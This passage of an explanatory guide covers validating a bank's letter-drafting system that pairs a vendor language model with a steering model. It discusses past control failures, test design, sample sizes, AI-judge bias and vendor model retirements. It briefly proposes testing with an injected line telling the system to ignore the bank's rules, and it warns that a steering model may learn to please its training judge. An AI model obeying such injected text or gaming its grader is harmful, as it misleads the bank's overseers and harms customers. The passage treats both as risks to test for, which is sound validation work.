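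The New York figures come from National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*, and the CFPB reports its penalty in *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026) reports that Equifax denies liability in the class action and says the error did not affect any information in consumers' credit reports. The settlement was still a proposal in October, according to KIRO 7's *Equifax agrees to proposed $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026). If all 4 million people claimed, they would get about $25 each before legal fees.

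The public documents don't fully explain which check failed. The CFPB found that Equifax had not used "reasonable and adequate procedures" when it updated the code. According to the law firm Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025), Equifax agreed in the New York settlement to update its change-control policies and improve training. Equifax therefore already had such policies, but either they had a gap or someone did not follow them.

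The same thing could happen inside the fictional bank's own software. Suppose a developer fixes the date at 1 March to test a new template, and the test version goes live by mistake. In April, a customer who missed her 28 March payment writes to ask for a payment plan. The software looks up her record as of 1 March and finds no missed payments, so the steering model recommends a plan she no longer qualifies for, and the base model describes it accurately. Both models work as they did in validation. A test on 2 March might not have caught the mistake either, because the fixed date would have been only one day behind.

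It could also happen at the vendor, as when infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers in 2025. Like the lenders, the bank would then be using a product whose name hadn't changed and depending on the vendor to say that something had gone wrong.

Another Equifax error from March 2022 duplicated debt-collection entries in 46,400 people's files. Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but took until at least November to remove all the duplicates, and found another 10,000 older ones while doing so. Correcting the code does not correct its effects, so if the fictional bank sends wrong letters for three weeks, it will need a record of which customers received them, what each letter said and which customers acted on it.

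### What routine inspections find

Four cases that ended in losses and penalties are weak evidence of how often model controls fail, because serious failures become public while a validator's success in stopping a faulty model goes unreported. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro zone's largest banks, provides a broader survey. Its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) covers models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need against bad loans, market losses and the failure of trading partners.

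Between 2017 and 2019 the ECB carried out 200 on-site investigations of the internal models that 65 banks used to calculate their capital requirements. It made more than 5,000 findings, an average of 25 per investigation, and considered about a third of them material. The models were already in use, which requires a supervisor's permission and validation by the bank itself.

Many of the models understated risk. The ECB announced that the corrections added about €275 billion, or 12%, to the investigated models' risk-weighted assets, a total that gives riskier loans and investments more weight. One reason was that banks had underestimated how much they lose when a borrower defaults, according to Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021). Because capital requirements depend on this total, the banks looked less safe after the review. Their main capital ratio, which compares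 their best-quality capital with their risk-weighted assets, fell by 0.71 percentage points, according to GlobalCapital's *ECB* (2021).

Honest mistakes should overstate risk in some cases and understate it in others, so they partly cancel out. A net error of 12% in the banks' favour suggests that incentives influenced the modelling, since a lower risk figure lets a bank hold less capital. It doesn't prove this, because supervisors look harder for understated risk than for overstated risk, and part of the 12% may reflect the ECB's effort to make banks apply the rules in the same way.

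In the review, the ECB confirmed that banks could keep using their internal models, sometimes under conditions, and set deadlines for corrections. Most of its findings had no material effect. Weaknesses are therefore common in approved models, but few lead to anything like JPMorgan's loss.

For a steered system, the matching weaknesses would be mundane. The bank might have too few test messages from people with mortgages, approved answers that predate a change in its hardship rules, or a template edit that nobody recorded. Capital models are very different from language models, but experienced supervisors found an average of 25 problems in each investigation of capital models that banks had already validated. If the first validation report on a new combination of models lists no weaknesses, the review was probably not thorough enough, and the bank's managers should be worried.

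### Sound rules or incomplete ones?

One defence of the existing rules is that they were sound and these firms did not follow them. When JPMorgan's model failed, for example, the 2011 US guidance was already in force. It asked for independent review and for tests of a revised model against the original, and a careful reviewer with a calculator could have found the formula error. The ECB also found banks failing to meet existing requirements. If this defence is right, more rules would mostly create work for firms that already comply, and supervisors should focus on enforcement.

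Critics can reply that rules which fail under commercial pressure are incomplete. Somebody nearly always wants a model approved quickly, so a review process that works only without time pressure will rarely be much use. TSB, a British bank, faced similar pressure from a fixed go-live date before its failed computer migration in 2018.

One way to judge between these positions is to ask whether each firm could have written a rule in advance, at reasonable cost, that would have blocked what happened.

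| Case | Check in place | How it failed | Rule that might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Independent approval and a VaR limit | Overruled, after incomplete testing | Keep applying the old measure to the limit until both models have run side by side |
| SVB | Limits on interest-rate risk | Overruled | A new assumption cannot end a breach without approval from outside management |
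| Two Sigma | None on parameter changes until June 2022, then written requests | Missing, then too weak | The database accepts a change only after a second, independent person approves it |
| Equifax | Procedures for updating code | Skipped or inadequate | The live server rejects any code that has not passed the release tests |

The labels simplify what happened. Nobody formally overruled JPMorgan's reviewers, who approved a process despite having seen its flaws. Two Sigma's slow response to its engineers had much the same effect as overruling them.

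All four rules would have been practical, so the critics have the better argument overall. Their case is strongest for SVB, because a risk limit has an obvious gap if managers can choose how to measure the risk. It is also strong for Two Sigma, where employees had identified the missing control more than two years before the modeller's changes began. The defence works better for JPMorgan, because proper testing under its existing rules should have exposed the formula error. Equifax could support either side, depending on whether someone broke the release procedure or the procedure had a gap.

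These rules were harder to write than they look in hindsight, and each has a drawback. If the fictional bank discovers that its steering model is leaving out the sentence about interest, a rule requiring weeks of side-by-side running would keep the faulty version in use. The bank could allow emergency changes that make the letters more cautious, such as having software insert the missing sentence, and require the full process for everything else. But emergency exceptions tend to become more common over time, so someone outside the hardship team should count them.

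Rules are also less useful against the most senior people, because managers who can change an assumption to end a breach can often change the rule against doing so. The fictional bank's validators should therefore be able to take the results under both the old and new grading rules directly to the board's risk committee. They would still need to be willing to go to the committee, and JPMorgan's reviewers might not have been.

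The bank can enforce rules in software for the components it owns. It can log every change to the steering strength, keep test code off the live system and require two people to release a new template. An unannounced change by the vendor would bypass all of these controls, and the bank could find it only by testing the combined system's output.

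## Testing the combination before it is used

Before launch, the fictional bank needs to know how often its two models together write a wrong draft, which customers get those drafts, and whether steering makes errors more or less common. Its validators can find out by sending prompts and grading the replies, so they can run the most important tests despite the vendor's secrecy.

### Purpose and pass marks

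The validators start with a written statement of intended use. The combination drafts replies in English to customers who have one personal loan and say they cannot make a payment, and an employee checks every draft. The intended use excludes mortgages, business loans and formal complaints. The statement also names the exact versions of the base model, steering model and template, and their settings. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for AI agents, under which test evidence applies to the system as the institution has configured it, not to the vendor's product.

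Next, the validators decide what counts as a wrong draft. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, advise institutions to define correct, acceptable, incomplete and unsafe behaviour before they choose any metric, along with the cases that a person should take over. The bank might write the following rules:

| Type of case | Example of an unacceptable draft | Pass mark |
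|---|---|---|
| Customer qualifies for the plan | Says that interest stops | At most 5% wrong, and steering spoils at most 2% |
| Customer does not qualify | Offers the plan anyway | No failures in 300 cases |
| Customer mentions illness or a death | Offers a plan without referring her to a specialist | No failures in 300 cases |
| Message is outside the intended use | Answers a mortgage question with personal loan rules | At most 5% get a draft instead of going to an employee |

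These figures are examples. The bank should set its own before the first run, because choosing them after seeing the scores could repeat SVB's mistake of changing the measurement instead of the risk. Hsu and colleagues also want minimum results set in advance, and under their scheme a system that fails a safety minimum can't be approved even if its average performance is high.

### Comparing three versions

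The validators send the same messages through three versions of the system: the base model alone, the base model with an untrained or neutral steering model, and the full combination. An untrained steering model is the small model before the bank trained it. A neutral one always gives the same harmless advice, such as "use the account record". The validators keep the account records, settings and base model version the same across all three versions.

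Comparing the full combination with the base model alone shows what steering does for customers. Also testing the base model with an untrained advisor helps to explain the difference. In the school maths test by Lingam and colleagues, the best combination beat the base model alone by 22.67 points. Adding an untrained advisor accounted for 2.57 of those points, and training the advisor accounted for the other 20.10.

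A bank that doesn't test the base model alone could badly overestimate how much its steering model helps. In the tax test by Asawa and colleagues, the untrained advisor made the base model perform worse, and about half of the trained advisor's lead over the untrained one only made up for that drop.

The bank should also test a fourth version, the simple rival described earlier, in which ordinary software copies the relevant facts into the prompt. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) argues for a similar control when AI agents help banks validate other models. An agent gets credit for detecting a fault only if the bank's ordinary automated tests missed it. Ahmadi Achachlouei tried this scoring on five scripted stand-ins for agents. Four were flawed, yet each of those four found three of the five planted faults, because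 the ordinary tests had already reported those three. Similarly, the steering model deserves no credit for an interest sentence that simple software would also have produced.

### Counting harm case by case

An average can improve while steering makes many individual replies worse, as the hardship example showed. The validators can prevent gains from hiding losses by comparing the two scores for each case:

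change = score with steering − score without steering

harm = average size of the negative changes, counting every other case as zero

Suppose each draft scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and that in 1,000 cases steering fixes 50 wrong drafts and breaks 30 correct ones. The average score rises by 2 percentage points, but harm, the share of cases that steering breaks, is 3 percentage points. The penalty in ExecTune's training is based on the same difference.

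The steering model fixes 50 drafts and breaks 30, so 20 fewer customers get a wrong letter. That is a good reason to approve it even though it does some harm. But the 30 broken drafts may contain worse mistakes than the 50 it fixed, or may mostly go to one group of customers. The validators should therefore read all 30, and the bank should set separate limits on total errors and on the drafts that the steering model breaks.

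Some of the harm that steering appears to cause is due to chance, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If an unsteered system failed at random in 5% of cases, comparing two runs over the same 1,000 cases would show about 48 broken drafts (acceptable in the first run but not the second) and about 48 fixed ones (the reverse). Real failures tend to cluster on difficult cases, so the actual numbers should be lower. The bank can measure them by running the base model twice on the same cases and comparing the results.

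McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether the difference between the number of fixes and breaks is larger than chance would explain. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of 20 cases in which a new method fixes eight and breaks one. The test ignores the 11 cases where both methods did equally well. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to one would happen about 4% of the time.

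### How many cases the bank needs

Suppose the base model alone gets 5% of cases wrong and the combination gets 7% wrong. The bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size (80% power) and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference if the two versions are equally good (5% significance).

If each version answers a separate set of messages, the bank needs about 2,200 per version:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200

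The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for 5% significance and 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.02 is the difference to detect.

If both versions answer the same messages, the number depends on how many drafts steering changes. When it breaks 3% and fixes 1%, the bank needs about 780 messages:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 + 0.01 − 0.02²) / 0.02² ≈ 780

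Using the same cases for both versions helps because a difficult message is usually difficult for both, so its difficulty cancels out. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the general formula and applies it to 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, where using the same cases typically roughly halved the number required. The reduction is smaller if steering changes more drafts. If steering breaks 6% of drafts and fixes 4%, the net loss is still 2 points, but the bank needs about 1,950 cases.

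Kotawala also warns that common statistical calculators make it easy to underestimate how many cases a test needs. They give a figure for separate samples, which users may then reduce to allow for shared cases. In one example, this reduction gave 515 cases with three of five calculators, when the right answer was 1,028. Validators can avoid the problem by working out the formula themselves.

Small tests often miss real differences. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) describes a test with 60 tasks that would have detected a true 5-point improvement only 7.9% of the time. Detecting it reliably would have taken 157 tasks. A bank that ran 60 cases and found "no significant harm" would therefore have learned very little. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, addresses this by allowing a verdict of inconclusive as well as pass and fail. A system passes only if the test finds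 no significant drop and was large enough to detect one.

These numbers apply to each type of case the bank wants to assess separately. If customers who don't qualify for the plan send one message in ten, a random sample would need 7,800 messages to include 780 of theirs. The validators should instead deliberately collect more messages of the rarer types.

For the most serious mistakes, the pass mark is zero failures. After *n* cases without a failure, the bank can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Ahmadi Achachlouei calculates that 12 cases without a failure still allow a rate of 22%, and that a 1% limit takes 299. Even after meeting the 1% limit, a bank that sends 50,000 of these letters a year could make almost 500 serious mistakes annually. A 0.1% limit would take about 3,000 cases. Ten rewordings of one message don't count as ten cases, because they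 are likely to succeed or fail together.

### Trying to make the combination fail

The validators should also vary the inputs to find where the combination fails. With token-level steering, they can rerun the cases at strengths of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If errors rise sharply just above the strength the bank plans to use, a small mistake in the setting could do a lot of damage.

Text steering has no strength setting, but stronger or weaker wording has a similar effect. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) repeatedly asked a small Gemini model to name the best album ever. At the lowest temperature they used, it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of 50 runs. That fell to 74% when the prompt called the album overrated, and to zero when the user said they disliked it. The bank can change its template from "consider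 this advice" to "follow this advice" and count the errors under each.

In another test, the validators replace the steering model's advice with the false statement that interest stops and check whether the base model corrects it from the account record. Suppose the draft repeats the error in 70 of 100 cases. If the steering model's real advice is wrong 4% of the time and the base model repeats those errors at the same rate, about 2.8% of drafts will contain an error from the advice.

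The test set also needs messages unlike the training examples, because the advisors that Lingam and colleagues trained on one programming test ranked differently on another. Hsu and colleagues suggest difficult scenarios such as conflicting instructions, outdated data and instructions hidden in outside material. For the bank, these could be a letter from a customer's daughter, a month-old account record, and a message with a line telling the system to ignore the bank's rules.

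The validators should run each case several times. If a case produces a wrong draft in 10% of runs, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, and ten runs will still miss it 35% of the time. Repeated runs show how stable the drafts are, but the bank still needs just as many different cases.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino, of the Spanish financial firms BBVA and VidaCaixa, show why even simple questions need repeated testing. They described to a Gemini model a borrower whose debt payments took 40% of her income, and gave it rules that clearly made her medium risk. They asked for the classification in five ways, 100 times each at three temperatures. The rate of wrong "high risk" answers depended strongly on the wording, and asking the model to review the figures did not reliably help.

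With one wording, some replies began with "high risk" and then gave the correct answer. Accuracy was 100% if the graders counted the final answer, and lower if they counted the first. The bank needs a rule for such cases too. A letter that says interest stops and then says it continues should fail, because the customer may remember only the first statement.

### The five pillars and four levels of evidence

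The bank has to check more than the quality of the drafts. In a July 2026 paper, Payzun and colleagues at the consultancy Prometeia argue that a financial institution should validate the whole system around a language model. They divide the work into five pillars, which are separate areas to assess rather than steps to follow in order.

| Pillar | Main type of evidence | Question for the payment letters |
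|---|---|---|
| Data | Quantitative | Do the test messages include every group of customers the bank serves? |
| Model design | Qualitative | Why use a trained advisor instead of a fixed prompt? |
| Performance | Quantitative | How many drafts of each type are wrong? |
| Model use and governance | Qualitative | Who can change the template, and who reviews the change? |
| IT architecture and implementation | Quantitative | What happens to a customer's message if the vendor's service stops? |

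They also describe four levels of evidence. Black-box evidence is the customer's message and the finished draft. Grey-box evidence adds some of what happened in between, such as the account record and the steering model's advice. White-box evidence is the full record of every step, though at the fictional bank this would not include the base model's internals. The last level, ablation and replay, means rerunning cases with one part removed or swapped. The three-way comparison is this kind of test, and the bank can use the same technique later to find the cause of a failure.

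The levels are useful because a correct draft can hide a fault. If the steering model gives the incorrect advice that interest stops, and the base model happens not to follow it, the draft passes a black-box test, but a grey-box test shows that the steering model needs more training.

This is a position paper by a consultancy, based on its staff's experience of validating such systems for financial institutions. It reports no experiment, so it offers no evidence that banks using the five pillars catch more faults than other banks. The fictional bank can use it as a checklist, but the paper gives no sample sizes, so the bank still has to work out how much testing is enough.

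### How reliable are AI judges?

Running 780 cases through three versions five times each produces 11,700 drafts. At two minutes per draft, one person would need 390 hours to grade them. Many developers now give this work to another language model, known as an AI judge.

Payzun and colleagues list 19 problems with AI judges. For example, a judge may prefer longer answers, reward confident but invented references, or favour models from its own family. Several judges may agree on a wrong answer because they share a blind spot. The paper recommends detailed grading rules, fixed judge versions, comparison with human grades, and expert review when judges disagree. Other researchers have measured several of these problems.

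#### How often judges agree with people

Accuracy depends on the task. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models follow research integrity rules, GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority of three human graders on 90.8% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5%. Agreement was lowest when the prompt disguised the improper request.

AI judges agree with people less often on financial writing. *ICBCBench* (2026) found that AI judges and human experts preferred the same long financial report in 72.9% of comparisons, which was still higher than the agreement among the experts. *Fund2Persona* (2026) found 78.7% agreement on personalised financial advice, where guessing would give 50%, but its 15 human evaluators each saw only ten examples. Both tasks asked for an overall preference, whereas the bank can ask narrower questions, such as whether the draft says that interest continues, and use ordinary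 software to check the payment amount and date.

Small changes in procedure can also alter a judge's verdict. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had judges compare pairs of answers, then swapped the order of the answers. The newest MiniMax model they tested changed its verdict 14.7% of the time. Asking the same judge repeatedly barely improved accuracy, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. The smallest judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

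#### Correcting for the judge's errors

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how a judge's mistakes distort a score:

share passed = share correct × acceptance rate + share wrong × (1 − catch rate)

The acceptance rate is the share of correct drafts that the judge passes, and the catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that it fails. Suppose these are 95% and 70%. If 95% of the base model's drafts are correct, the judge passes 91.75% of them. If 93% of the combination's drafts are correct, the judge passes 90.45%. The true gap of 2 points appears as a gap of 1.3 points in the judge's results, so the bank would need a larger test to detect it.

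The bank can reverse the calculation:

corrected score = (share passed + catch rate − 1) / (acceptance rate + catch rate − 1)

This gives the right answers of 95% and 93%, provided the bank knows both rates. To estimate them, people must grade some of the same drafts as the judge. With 100 correct drafts and 100 wrong ones, the formula of Lee and colleagues gives a margin of error of about 6 points, however many drafts the judge grades. With 1,000 correct drafts, the margin falls to about 2 points. An AI judge therefore saves much less human work than it first appears to, at least when the bank is looking for small differences.

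The human grades contain mistakes too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how those mistakes affect the estimate of the judge's accuracy. The bank could have two specialists grade each draft separately and discuss any disagreement.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring the judge once and using the same correction for every version can reverse a result. Suppose steering makes wrong drafts sound more confident, so that the judge catches only 40% of them instead of 70%. It then passes 92.55% of the combination's drafts, compared with 91.75% of the base model's. Correcting both scores with the 70% rate widens this false lead, because the combination now appears to score 96.2% against the base model's 95%, when it is really 2 points behind.

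Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in a real test on biology questions, where the judges were much better at grading one model's answers than another's. The fictional bank should therefore measure the judge's accuracy separately on steered and unsteered drafts.

### Can validators be independent if the vendor's model is the judge?

Suppose the bank's validators have no connection with the team that built the steering model, but they grade its drafts with a model from the base model's vendor. Although the validators are independent, much of their evidence comes from a model related to the system they are testing.

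Models tend to favour their own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers to each question with the authorship hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias appeared with and without a list of grading criteria.

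Narrow yes-or-no questions don't remove this bias either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contained commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it themselves. They also favoured models from their own family. On a set of medical conversations, however, several judges were harder on their own answers than on those of unrelated models.

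All three versions of the bank's system use the same base model, so a judge model from the same vendor may overrate all of them about equally. The comparison between steered and unsteered drafts could then be fairly sound even if the measured failure rates were too low. The bias would matter more when the bank compares its drafts with letters from ordinary software or another vendor's model.

Using a judge from another vendor should reduce favouritism, but it does less about shared mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges from the GPT, Claude and Grok families. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

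3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Judges from different vendors shared about as many errors with each other as three Gemini models did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found shared errors in medical conversations. When a specialised judging model gave a wrong verdict, three language models repeated it 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

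The validators can use the vendor's model to sort drafts, but its judgments should not be their only evidence that the failure rate is acceptable. They should choose the cases and write the grading rules themselves. Specialists should grade a random sample without knowing which version wrote each draft, and read every draft in the categories where the bank accepts no failures. The model that judges the drafts should be different from any that scored the steering model during training, because the steering model may have learned to produce whatever that judge scores highly.

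### What to ask the vendor, and what to attach to an approval

The vendor knows things that testing may not reveal. Hsu and colleagues treat a vendor's own test results as useful evidence but never as a substitute for testing the bank's system. The bank should ask for them anyway, and plan for a refusal:

| Request to the vendor | What the bank can do if the vendor refuses |
|---|---|
| Test results on letters to borrowers, by language | Run its own tests and exclude any language it has not tested |
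| A list of parts that can change under a pinned version | Assume that any part can change, and repeat a fixed set of tests regularly |
| Known weaknesses and recent incidents | Start with fewer customers and more checking |
| A deadline for telling customers about serious faults | Keep every draft so that it can trace affected customers itself |
| Written limits on storing and reusing messages | Remove personal details first, or choose another vendor |

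The validators should record each refusal in their report. Extra testing can make up for some missing information, but it cannot show what the vendor does with customers' messages. If the vendor won't specify in a contract how it handles those messages, the bank has good reason to choose another vendor.

Payzun and colleagues give three possible outcomes for a validation: approval, conditional approval and rejection. Conditional approval suits a combination that passes on some types of case but not others. Suppose the fictional bank's system meets its limits for customers who qualify for the payment plan, but in one of 300 cases offers the plan to a customer who doesn't qualify. The true failure rate could be as high as 1.6%. The bank could approve the system for customers who qualify and have ordinary software send everyone else to an employee before either model sees the message.

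The bank could also introduce the system gradually. In shadow mode, the combination drafts replies to real messages, but employees write and send their own. In a canary release, the bank uses the drafts for a small share of customers first. Both methods test the combination on messages that the validators did not think of, and shadow mode does so without putting customers at risk.

If the approval depends on an employee checking every draft, the bank has to test that check as well. Hsu and colleagues suggest mixing deliberately wrong proposals into reviewers' normal work and blocking them from taking effect. If employees catch 60% of the planted errors and 5% of ordinary drafts are wrong, about 2% of letters would still go out with a mistake. Employees may catch fewer errors as they get used to drafts that are nearly always right, so the bank should repeat the test after a few months.

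The approval should also have an end date and a list of events that cancel it sooner. Hsu and colleagues propose both, and distinguish changes that void the evidence from those that require only a partial retest. For the payment letters, a new base model or steering model would void the evidence, but changing the bank's postal address in the template would not.

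## When the vendor changes the base model

The fictional bank approved its combination with one named base model, which the vendor will eventually change. In an announced replacement, the vendor releases a newer model but keeps serving the old one, so the bank chooses when to move. In a forced retirement, the vendor sets a date when it will stop serving the old model. In a silent change, the vendor keeps the model's name but changes something behind it without notice.

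| Kind of change | Warning | Can the bank run old and new side by side? | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced replacement | The old model stays available | Yes, for as long as the vendor serves both | Switching because the new model scores better on average |
| Forced retirement | Usually two to six months | Yes, until the date | Starting too late to test properly |
| Silent change | None | No, it has only the old drafts it stored | Not noticing |

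### How long a pinned version lasts

Pinning a version lets a bank ignore new releases and avoid some silent changes, but the vendor will still retire that version. OpenAI released the pinned version of GPT-5 in August 2025 and will shut it down on 11 December 2026. GPT-5.1 will last about as long, from November 2025 to 1 April 2027. A bank that adopted either model on its release day would have 16 months to validate a new combination, and one that adopted it later would have less.

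The minimum notice depends on the vendor and the kind of model:

| Kind of model | Minimum notice of retirement |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days |
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialised variants such as coding models | 3 months |
| OpenAI, preview models | Can be as short as 2 weeks |

OpenAI gave users three months' notice of the shutdown of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the mini versions of both. One user on OpenAI's developer forum described the shutdown as "without required notice".

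The vendor's recommended replacement can change during the notice period. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on the same forum, a developer listed GPT-5.5 as the recommended replacement for GPT-5. By mid-November, OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A bank that had already validated its advisor with GPT-5.5 could still use that model, but would be a generation behind when it switched.

A developer started the thread by asking whether the undated name "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after OpenAI shut down the dated version, and which model it would then point to. On OpenAI's current list, both names stop working on the same day. That is inconvenient but safe, because if the undated name had kept working, the bank's messages would have gone to a model the bank had never tested.

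The deadline for switching models also depends on how the bank buys access. Claude Opus 4 left Anthropic's API on 15 June 2026, according to *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the automation software company Make. But customers of the data platform Snowflake had to move by 1 May, 45 days earlier, according to Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*.

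OpenAI publishes shutdown dates through its API, so the bank's software can check them every day instead of relying on an email that may go to a former employee. In some cases OpenAI also sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date. Anthropic warns that models awaiting retirement are likely to be less reliable than current ones, so service may be worse than normal during the notice period.

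### Does the old advisor work with the new model?

The bank could keep its steering model and connect it to the new base model. Asawa and colleagues tested this by moving advisors, without further training, to base models that weren't used to train them.

| Task and measure | Advisor trained with | Moved to | New base model alone | New base model with advisor | Original combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
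| US tax, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 | 31.2 | 53.6 | 76.8 |
| Translation from Kalamang, overlap with a reference | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 45.8 |
| Translation from Kalamang, overlap with a reference | GPT-4o mini | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 | 45.8 |
| Review length, score out of 1 | GPT-4o mini | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.433 | 0.836 | 0.94 |
| Software issues, average steps (fewer is better) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 | 14.4 |
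| Software issues, average steps (fewer is better) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 14.4 |

In all six transfers, the new base model did better with the advisor than without it. In the tax test, however, the combination got 76.8% of cases right with GPT-4.1 mini and only 53.6% with GPT-5. The advisor still helped, since GPT-5 alone scored 31.2%. But a bank with a pass mark of 70% would have had to reject the new combination, which also did worse than GPT-4.1 mini alone (64.8%). Asawa and colleagues have no clear explanation for GPT-5's poor result.

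With only 25 test cases, the scores of 76.8%, 53.6% and 31.2% correspond to about 19, 13 and 8 correct answers, and the margin of error on the 53.6% is nearly 20 points either way. Both base models date from 2025, and OpenAI will no longer offer either in the ordinary way after 14 January 2027. The exact scores are therefore a poor guide to how a current model would score.

Whether the advisor still helps is a separate question from whether the combination still passes. To answer the first, the bank compares the new base model's results with and without advice. To answer the second, it compares the new combination's results with the limits it set before launch. A team that wants to keep its steering model may report only the gain from advice, which was 22.4 points in the tax test.

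In the translation test, by contrast, GPT-5 alone already scored slightly higher than the original combination, and the advisor added only 1.6 points. A bank in that position might do better to drop the advisor than to validate it again.

The moves to Claude are encouraging because they are between vendors. Large models read plain-English advice about equally well, so a bank that uses text steering is less tied to its vendor than one that has fine-tuned the vendor's model. Asawa and colleagues say that an advisor gives the largest gains to the base model it trained with, but their results are mixed. The tax advisor added 12.0 points to GPT-4.1 mini and 22.4 to GPT-5, which had more room to improve.

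Readers should also check which base model a quoted gain belongs to. Asawa and colleagues report in their summary that Gemini 3 Pro's steps fell by 24.6%, but the drop from 31.7 steps to 26.3 is 17%. The 24.6% figure matches Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model the advisor trained with.

### Right answers that break

Even a new combination with a better score can get cases wrong that the old one got right. Suppose the bank runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 messages:

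| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but 45 answers that were right become wrong. These are negative flips, and the negative flip rate is 45 / 900, or 5%. The harm measure that the validators used before launch divides by all 1,000 cases and would give 4.5%, so a bank should state which figure it quotes.

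More than half of the new version's 80 errors are ones the old version did not make. Employees who have spent a year correcting drafts know where the old version went wrong, and may look less carefully at the messages it always handled well. If the 45 flips are mostly letters to customers who don't qualify for a plan, the new version, despite its higher average, could also fail a limit that the old one met.

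#### How many answers flip

Some base model updates change results much more than others. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept two prompts fixed and changed the model. The prompts asked the model to grade, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answered a search query. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, accuracy with the simpler prompt fell from 56% to 36% on one set of queries and from 60% to 39% on another. With the more detailed prompt, accuracy rose on both sets. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash, only 2.3% of grades under the simpler prompt went from right to wrong.

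Yu and colleagues say that the change to GPT-5 mini lost 28.0% of the older model's correct judgments. That would have lowered accuracy by at most 17 points, but it fell by 20 to 22. The 28.0% must therefore be a share of all judgments, which means that nearly half of the judgments that had been correct became wrong. If the Gemini figure is also a share of all judgments, that update made about 5% of the previously correct judgments wrong.

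They conclude that users should revalidate a prompt at every model update. That advice applies to the bank's AI judge as well as its base model, because the judge also grades text. If the judge's vendor updates it, the bank's scores can change even though its letters haven't. The bank should never change the judge and the base model at the same time. After the judge changes, specialists should check its grades before the bank relies on them.

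#### Predicting which answers will flip

If a signal could identify the answers likely to become wrong after an update, the bank could send only those to a specialist. Sheng and Lu (August 2026) looked for such a signal in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They studied updates between open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, on multiple-choice questions, maths and programming. Some signals measured how confident the new model was in its answer, and others measured how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's.

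The best signal depended on the task and the model update. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and easier maths, while shifts in probability added more on harder maths and programming. Combining several signals rarely beat using the best single one.

Sheng and Lu first tested the signals only on questions that the old model had answered correctly. On one multiple-choice test, confidence ranked a broken answer as riskier than an unbroken one 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a live system has no answer key to identify which old answers were right. When Sheng and Lu included every question, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%.

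They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In one programming test, this raised the score by 1.8 points, or about three problems. In other cases, the old model's errors on questions the new model would have got right cancelled out its corrections. The fictional bank could not use this method because most of the signals require access to the model's internals, and the bank cannot send questions to the old model once the vendor retires it. It has to grade the new version's answers instead.

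### Carrying training over to a new model

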